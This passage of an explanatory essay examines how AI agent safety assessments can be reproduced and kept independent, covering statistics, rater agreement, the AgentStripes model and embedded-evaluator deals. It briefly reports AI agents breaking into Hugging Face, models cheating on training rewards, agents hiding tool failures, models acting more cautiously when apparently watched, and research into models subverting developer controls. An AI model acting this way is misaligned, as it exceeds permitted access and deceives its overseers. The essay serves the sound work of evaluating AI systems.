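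A standard must also specify what happens after a failure. An agent with a true rate of 78% should fail the 80% test, but with 50 runs it passes 44% of the time. If the vendor may start over after each failure and report only the pass, the agent's chance of passing within three attempts is 83%. The assessor could instead add the new runs to the old ones, but stopping as soon as the total reaches a passing rate also makes a wrong pass more likely, though to a lesser degree. The standard should therefore fix the number of runs, or the points at which the assessor may stop, and require a record of every attempt.

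These calculations treat every run as independent, but 500 runs of ten scripts are not independent. If one of the ten scripts is unusually hard, running it 50 times accurately measures the agent's trouble with that script but doesn't show how the agent would handle other customers. This may be why Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in their success rates fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off. An assessor who can run 500 conversations will usually learn more from running 100 scripts five times each than from running ten scripts 50 times each.

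### Separating luck from the laboratory

Two assessors can also disagree because they work differently, for example if one writes harder customers. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, separates such differences from luck by writing each result as

*y* = *m* + *B* + *e*

where *m* is the average over all laboratories, *B* is the amount by which a particular laboratory tends to be high or low, and *e* is the random error that remains when one laboratory repeats its own test. The variances add up:

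σ<sub>R</sub><sup>2</sup> = σ<sub>L</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>r</sub><sup>2</sup>

The reproducibility variance (R) is the sum of the variance between laboratories (L) and the repeatability variance within them (r).

Suppose three bodies each test the refund agent twice. The first finds that it pays 79% and then 85% of valid claims correctly, the second 85% and 91%, and the third 73% and 79%. Each pair differs by six points, so the variance within bodies is 18. The bodies' averages are 82, 88 and 76, which have a variance of 36. Some of that is chance, because each average comes from only two results, so we subtract 18/2 = 9. This leaves a variance between bodies of 27, which is 60% of the total variance of 45 (27 + 18).

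ISO 5725 multiplies these standard deviations by 2.8 to set limits. About 95% of the time, two results from the same body should differ by less than about 12 points, and two from different bodies by less than about 19. A shop that sees 79% on one report and 91% on another would then know that the gap is not unusual. Three bodies are too few for a reliable estimate, but the method is the same with more.

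Extra runs reduce only the variation due to chance. If bodies really differ this much, and their long-run scores follow a bell curve around 82%, two bodies would still disagree on whether a system meets an 80% pass mark about 46% of the time, even with unlimited runs. Money for more runs would then be better spent on finding out why the bodies differ. A margin based only on the number of runs would also be too narrow, because it ignores the variance between bodies.

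### What the joint exercises compared

The closest thing to such a trial for AI agents is a series of joint exercises by the international network of government institutes. The third, which Seah and colleagues describe, was the first to deal with agents. Nine members took part. One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language.

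In that half, Singapore ran the main tests on its own platform. The other institutes translated the tasks and tools, then read the agents' work in their languages and marked it as pass or fail. The larger of the two models behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller in 14% to 35%. Each figure comes from a single run. With 156 tasks, luck alone can move a result near 46% by about eight points either way, so it doesn't easily explain the whole range. The models may behave less safely in some languages than in others, but the translations and annotators also differed. Some annotators chose pass or fail in doubtful cases where others wrote "not applicable", and they disagreed about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The design can't separate these causes, because each language had its own annotators.

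*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes an earlier exercise with a similar division of labour. Singapore tested two models in ten languages with over 6,000 translated prompts. Kenya marked the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. Work like this can improve a test a great deal. It measures differences between the people who mark the answers, but provides little evidence about whether a second laboratory would get the same result if it ran the whole evaluation itself.

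The other half of the third exercise came nearer. The UK, the European Union's AI Office and Australia all ran baseline tests of two open models with the same settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. They used the 79 hacking tasks and 40 harder ones from the Cybench benchmark. Each institute then changed different settings. The choice of benchmark affected success most, while removing a single tool or rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect. The statistical model behind these findings has terms for the tasks, the AI models and the settings. As described, it lacks the term ISO 5725 would need for the institute that ran the test.

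The write-ups also contradict each other on one result. Seah and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt Model E and left Model F unaffected, but the online summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, reports the reverse. One of the two presumably swapped the labels, and a reader with the scored runs could find out which in minutes.

UK AISI also reports that the models ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Several institutes using the same machines would run into the same faults, so their agreement would not show that the success rates were right.

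Two members of the network, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, have since tested agents for data leaks during routine tasks, partly because of inconsistencies between automated and human marking (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, 2026). The network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). A trial in which every institute tests the same agent from scratch, several times, would provide the missing figure.

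### Measuring agreement between raters

In the third exercise, two language models also judged the agents' work. On average, one disagreed with the human annotators on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. A judge that marked every task as a fail would have disagreed with the humans on roughly 35%, because the agents passed only about that share of tasks. Raw agreement therefore makes a judge look more accurate than it is whenever one answer is much more common than the other.

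Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. In the AgentLTL comparison, with 77.6% agreement against about 75% by chance, κ is only about 0.10.

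But κ can mislead when problems are rare. Suppose two people grade the same 200 refund conversations, and each finds two wrongful refunds, with none in common. They agree on 196 conversations, or 98%. Chance would produce slightly more than that, so κ is slightly below zero. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.98. The shop can't learn from either index that the graders did not agree on a single wrongful refund. Specific agreement, the share of one grader's findings that the other confirms (averaged over both), is zero here. A standard should require specific agreement on the finding that decides the verdict, with the general indices reported beside it.

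Krippendorff's alpha (α) works for any number of raters and can treat a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. It can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, but this can hide the disagreement that matters most. Like κ, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

### AgentStripes and its own reproducibility

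Naik and colleagues discovered this when they tested AgentStripes, their maturity model for agents. A maturity model assigns a level to how well something is built and run. AgentStripes gives one released version of an agent zero to seven stripes. It covers 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can continue without limit and whether actions with real effects wait for approval.

| Stripes | Name of the level | What the agent needs |
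|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not demonstrated | A basic requirement is missing or nobody could check it |
| 1 | Assessable | A documented purpose, instructions for running it, clear tool descriptions and no exposed passwords |
| 2 | Safeguarded as built | Adequate safeguards, according to its code or documentation |
| 3 and 4 | Demonstrated | Safety behaviours shown in the developer's own runs |
| 5 and 6 | Reproducible | Safety behaviours shown in published tests that anyone can rerun, or in the assessor's own test environment |
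| 7 | Independently tested | Safety behaviours shown by a tester independent of both developer and assessor |

Every level also requires a minimum score. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for its evidence, which runs from E0 (nobody could assess it) through E1 (documentation), E2 (code), E3 (the developer's runs) and E4 (a rerunnable suite) to E5 (tests by the assessor or an independent party). The rating is multiplied by a weight for the evidence, which is 0.5 for documentation, usually 0.7 for code, and 1 for E5 tests. A strong safeguard that the developer has only described therefore earns 3/3 × 0.5 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate one visible in the code, at 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.47. Some capabilities also act as gates, so an agent that lacks one stays at a lower level whatever its total score.

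AgentStripes also requires an agent at three stripes or above to pass each test scenario at least five times, with no failures. To test whether the agent reports failures honestly, the assessor injects at least ten tool errors, which at five repetitions each makes at least 50 runs. An agent that hid 5% of such failures would pass all 50 runs only 8% of the time, but one that hid 1% would pass 61% of the time. This test could catch faults like the refund agent's failure to mention the first kettle payment.

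Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agent projects, using only their code and documentation. Without evidence from runs, no project could get more than two stripes. Seventeen got one stripe and one got two. The other 12 were undetermined, nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. Three language-model judges rated each project from a dossier of at most 90,000 characters. For every gate they left open, the dossier lacked the material they needed, although the project contained it. Recording these projects as undetermined was right, since a zero would have penalized the developers for the assessor's selection of files.

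They then had new panels of three judges rate the projects again.

| What changed | Projects with the same level | κ for levels | α for ratings that both panels gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Judges, now confined to the dossier | 27 of 30 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Judges and, for most projects, the dossier | 11 of 22 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The levels were fairly stable when the evidence was the same. When the evidence differed, the two panels' levels matched on half the projects, about what chance would produce, yet the α for individual ratings hardly fell. This is because α covers only capabilities that both panels rated. When only one panel saw the file with the step limit, the other gave no rating, so the capability was left out of α. The missing rating still counted at the gate, and the level changed. Agreement on whether a gate capability got a rating at all was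 κ = 0.81 in the 30-project rerun and κ = 0.29 when the dossiers differed.

A separate trial showed the same dependence more directly. For nine projects, Naik and colleagues filled the dossier with files whose names suggested safeguards before adding anything else. This changed 23 of 54 safety ratings, whereas two panels that saw the same dossier differed on six of 54. None of the final levels changed.

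The figures come from small samples, and the eight and 22 projects were not chosen at random. Naik and colleagues also revised the rules after seeing results on the same 30 projects, and they set the gates by their own judgement. If the safety gate required only a basic safeguard instead of an adequate one, 13 of the 30 levels would change. The agreement results therefore apply only to this version of the rules, and they do not show whether an agent with more stripes does less harm. Still, Naik and colleagues published a result that makes their own method look weak, and they found no other maturity model for agents that reports how reproducible its levels are.

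### When the judges come from one family

All the judges in these panels were Claude models. In the first round, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 87 of the 90 answers and its predecessor wrote three, all from the same prompt. Their agreement shows that the procedure is stable, so a developer who submits the same dossier twice will probably get the same level. This is useful, because a procedure that gave conflicting results on identical evidence could not support any verdict. But AgentStripes's own developers ran every panel, so the result is closer to repeatability than to reproducibility.

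Agreement among judges also doesn't show that the ratings are correct. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Judges from one model family that use the same prompt probably fall between these extremes. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors inflate their agreement figures, and they plan to add human raters and judges from a second company.

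A second company would help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In the third joint exercise, two models served as judges. Both were more lenient than the human annotators for most languages, and both tended to miss inconsistencies in what an agent had done. The network's guidance advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, which can reveal a shared bias that comparing the models with each other would not. Human raters need the same check, because annotators in the exercise sometimes disagreed about the same piece of work.

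A standard could get more stable levels from AgentStripes by giving every panel the same dossier, but if that dossier is incomplete, the panels will agree on an incomplete answer. Naik and colleagues propose including every file that defines a gate, or letting judges ask for what they need. For the refund agent, the standard could list the records every panel receives, including the payment ledger and the database's access log. It could also require the second assessor to choose some of the evidence independently, in case the list omits a record that matters.

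## What an outside assessor needs: access, independence and protected tests

A second assessor of the refund agent can choose only from the evidence that other companies let them see. The vendor holds the conversation logs, the payment service holds the ledger, and the AI company holds the old versions of the model. The evidence a standard should require them to share depends on how the second assessor is supposed to reproduce the verdict.

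### Access for each kind of repetition

| Activity | Access it requires | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regrading | Records of every run, including abandoned ones, and the scoring procedure; reasoning traces if the verdict depends on why the system acted | Transcripts, tool calls, ledger entries and access log for all 200 conversations |
| Rerun | The exact system, the tests and the test software; a version without safeguards if the claim is about what the system could do | The dated model version, harness release 4.2, the customer scripts and a copy of the shop's database |
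| Fresh assessment | The exact system and the standard, with time to build new tests | The same agent, but none of the first assessor's scripts |

A verdict on the developer's own conduct also requires internal records and conversations with staff.

Developers now grant each of these kinds of access to somebody, though rarely all of them to one assessor. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Findings about a checkpoint may not hold for the released version. Each developer that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw reasoning traces, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's public models. Both had relaxed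 some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. The exercise suggests that such access is practical, although a competitor is not a disinterested assessor.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, considers reruns useful but demanding. An assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the first test, including the exact prompts. Assessors therefore tend to rerun only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This selectivity is reasonable if the assessor, not the developer, chooses which tests to rerun.

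Access is of little use to assessors without enough time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five working days with OpenAI's Astra before its release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for assessors' working conditions, advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'.

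Working inside a company may also affect an assessor's measurements. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An assessor who uses a company account could therefore see more cautious behaviour than customers will. The system's identity record should include who the test user appeared to be.

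### Secret tests and public tests

Publishing the tests helps a second assessor, but it also helps a vendor whose agent should fail. If the 200 customer scripts are public, the vendor can tune the agent to them, or the scripts may end up in the next model's training data. Other tests are dangerous to publish. Detailed questions about making a pathogen reveal part of the method, and criminals can use a published jailbreak until the developer fixes the weakness.

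Keeping tests secret also makes their flaws harder to find. Engineers found the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified by reading them. If the tests had been secret, outsiders would have seen only low scores and would probably have blamed the models.

According to UK AISI, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute proposes selective disclosure, in which evaluators would state their purpose and method openly but withhold sensitive details, such as biological or hacking datasets and insights into jailbreaks. The refund agent's assessor could publish the decision rule, the scoring software and 20 sample conversations, but not the tricks its pretend fraudsters used. Readers could then check how the assessor counts a wrongful refund, but not whether the hidden conversations were as well designed as the samples, or whether the assessor hid some to avoid embarrassment.

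A standard could instead publish a recipe for the tests and hold back the tests themselves. The recipe might specify that 50% of customers have a valid claim, 20% ask too late, 20% ask about someone else's order and 10% lie about damage. The assessor draws 200 customers from this distribution and publishes a hash of their scripts before the test. When the assessor retires and releases the scripts, anyone can use the hash to confirm that nobody swapped them after seeing the results. Until then, anyone with access to the agent can draw 200 customers of their own and run something close to a fresh assessment.

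Hidden tests can also reveal that an agent has learned the published examples. Suppose it handles 97% of 200 published conversations correctly, but only 88% of 200 hidden ones generated the same way. If the two sets were equally hard for the agent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

Until the assessor releases the scripts, the public has to trust that the assessor drew them fairly and did not leak them. Leaks are hard to rule out when the vendor rents its model from an AI company, because every test conversation passes through that company's servers. The company can promise not to store the conversations or train on them, but outsiders cannot check whether it keeps that promise. The method also works better for refunds, which are easy to vary, than for long and difficult tasks that are expensive to build. As with any standard, if the recipe omits something,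 every assessor who follows it will miss the same thing.

Some tests will always be too dangerous to release. A second accredited body (one whose competence a recognised authority has checked) could rerun assessments that use these tests in confidence. It would receive the same system, tests and records, and publish whether it reached the same verdict. But the public would learn only whether the two bodies agreed, and would have to trust that the shared tests were sound and that neither body was trying to keep the developer's business. The second body could reduce the risk of both relying on the same flawed tests by writing some of its own.

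Withholding the refund agent's test scripts at first and releasing them later would give the public the most to check, because little in them stays dangerous for long. A confidential rerun is probably the most outsiders can expect for tests involving biological weapons.

### The right to publish

METR reviewed the verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 under a nondisclosure agreement that gave Anthropic a general veto over publication. Anthropic removed nothing, so the veto did no visible harm to that review. But if a developer with the same veto blocked the three unfavourable reviews out of ten, readers would see seven favourable ones and not know the others existed.

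METR has seen some of what Anthropic withheld from the public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts with and without redactions. It also shared an unredacted report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which discusses the redactions in the public version.

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

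- Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies may redact only for a limited time, to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
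- Companies do not retaliate against unwelcome findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff, but not customers' sensitive data.

Several signatories run organisations that could get this work, so they have an interest in the outcome, though the first condition would also restrict them. The letter has a larger gap on reproducibility because none of its five conditions requires a common procedure. A company could meet them all and still receive a verdict that no other organisation could repeat.

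### From pledges to contracts

The debate had begun six days earlier, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and proposed that embedded evaluators check whether companies were slowing down. Krywko reports that Amodei offered the evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access."

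Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Two of the assessors give the fullest accounts of these agreements, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives further details of Apollo's terms.

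| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each person |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material on agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, with raw reasoning; selected internal tests, many old transcripts and safety documents |
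| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Independent conclusions; OpenAI can limit the published evidence, but not because it is unfavourable | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

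METR's terms at Anthropic come much closer to the letter's conditions, but they do not apply to every assessor there. Reuters reports that Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and that evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish.

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The ban on results from internal-only models is a serious limit, because the public will learn nothing from the pilot about models that OpenAI uses but has not released.

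METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR will set its own priorities within that run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this rule, and Apollo's right to report a refusal, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Requiring confirmation is partly useful because a second assessor can cite a confirmed fact but not an informal remark. But it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward fact out of the report whenever Apollo has no other proof.

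Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as voluntary work with credible partners but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge.

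The four assessors will also examine different things. Apollo will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, METR will study one training run, and Goodfire will help debug models. Even if OpenAI redacts nothing, the public will get separate findings that none of the other assessors has tried to reproduce.

UA.News reports that Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors regulators place in large banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas a regulator chooses the bank inspectors. Working on site can also make an assessor less critical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents, but that embedded auditors come to see the staff almost as friends. A standard could reduce this risk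 by requiring that embedded auditors rotate and that a colleague who never worked on site review their verdict.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators.

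Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He wrote in the same post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property.

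OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also described a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' open letter had covered, and denied that the researchers were fired for raising safety concerns. The statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, gives no details of the breach because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

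Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without OpenAI's evidence. The researchers had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI named METR among four organisations in November, so it did not end the relationship, but the narrower scope makes it arguable whether it pulled back. Another fear was that the remaining staff would stop talking. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC (2026).

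An assessor needs help from company employees who know where the records are and which questions to ask. A standard could protect these employees by listing in advance what they may tell an assessor and by providing a channel that their managers cannot read. The company could also use the list to tell when an employee had disclosed more than the standard permits.

### Who pays the assessor

CNBC reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. The evaluators' letter does not forbid this, because it rules out only payments that depend on the findings. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to large firms, which is harder to reconcile with the letter.

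Assessors that refuse payment from AI companies can still have incentives to please them. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that free use of AI companies' products and access to unpublished models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Donors can make an assessor less dependent on any one company. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Smaller organisations may not attract such sums, and donors can withdraw their support.

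*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund to which each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At that rate, a company that spends $19 billion would contribute $9.5 million, and one that spends $100 billion would contribute $50 million. The smaller sum would buy at least 15 limited audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated.

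The fund, not the companies, would choose and pay the assessors, so an assessor would not lose its next contract for writing an unfavourable report. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors and give them a protected way to report interference. They want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund and an independent non-profit to run it. The plan's weak point is that a company could still refuse to admit the assessor the fund chose, or stop paying in. Members would have to commit in advance to admitting the chosen assessors and continuing to pay, or a law would have to compel them. According to CNBC, Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

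### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A company cannot recall stolen model weights, and every additional person with access makes theft a little easier. An assessor who works with two competitors could carry a training method from one to the other without meaning to. METR, for example, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

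Early publication can also cause harm. If an assessor finds a way past a model's safeguards, the developer needs time to repair them before criminals read about it. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles OpenAI published in September provide for such a delay. A standard could allow the delay but set a deadline, so that a slow repair does not postpone publication indefinitely.

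The conflict is sharpest when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk, a problem that a person familiar with past negotiations described to Reuters. For example, the exact way a company rewards its model in training might explain why the model cheats, and might also be what a competitor most wants to know. An assessor can often report that the rewards encourage cheating without disclosing how they work, but readers then have to trust the assessor because they cannot examine the evidence.

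The need for secrecy can justify limits on who copies a document and how much of it is published. It is a weaker reason to let the developer alone decide which redactions are necessary. A second outside body could read the full report and state publicly whether the redacted parts would change the verdict. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can hold the company's managers to account, but it is not a third party because it is part of OpenAI's governance.

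For the refund agent, the conflict is much smaller. The assessor does not need the model's weights or training methods, and invented customers can replace the real ones in the test database. The vendor can show its harness to two assessors under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its hash. The AI company would have to keep the tested version of the model available while the verdict is in force.
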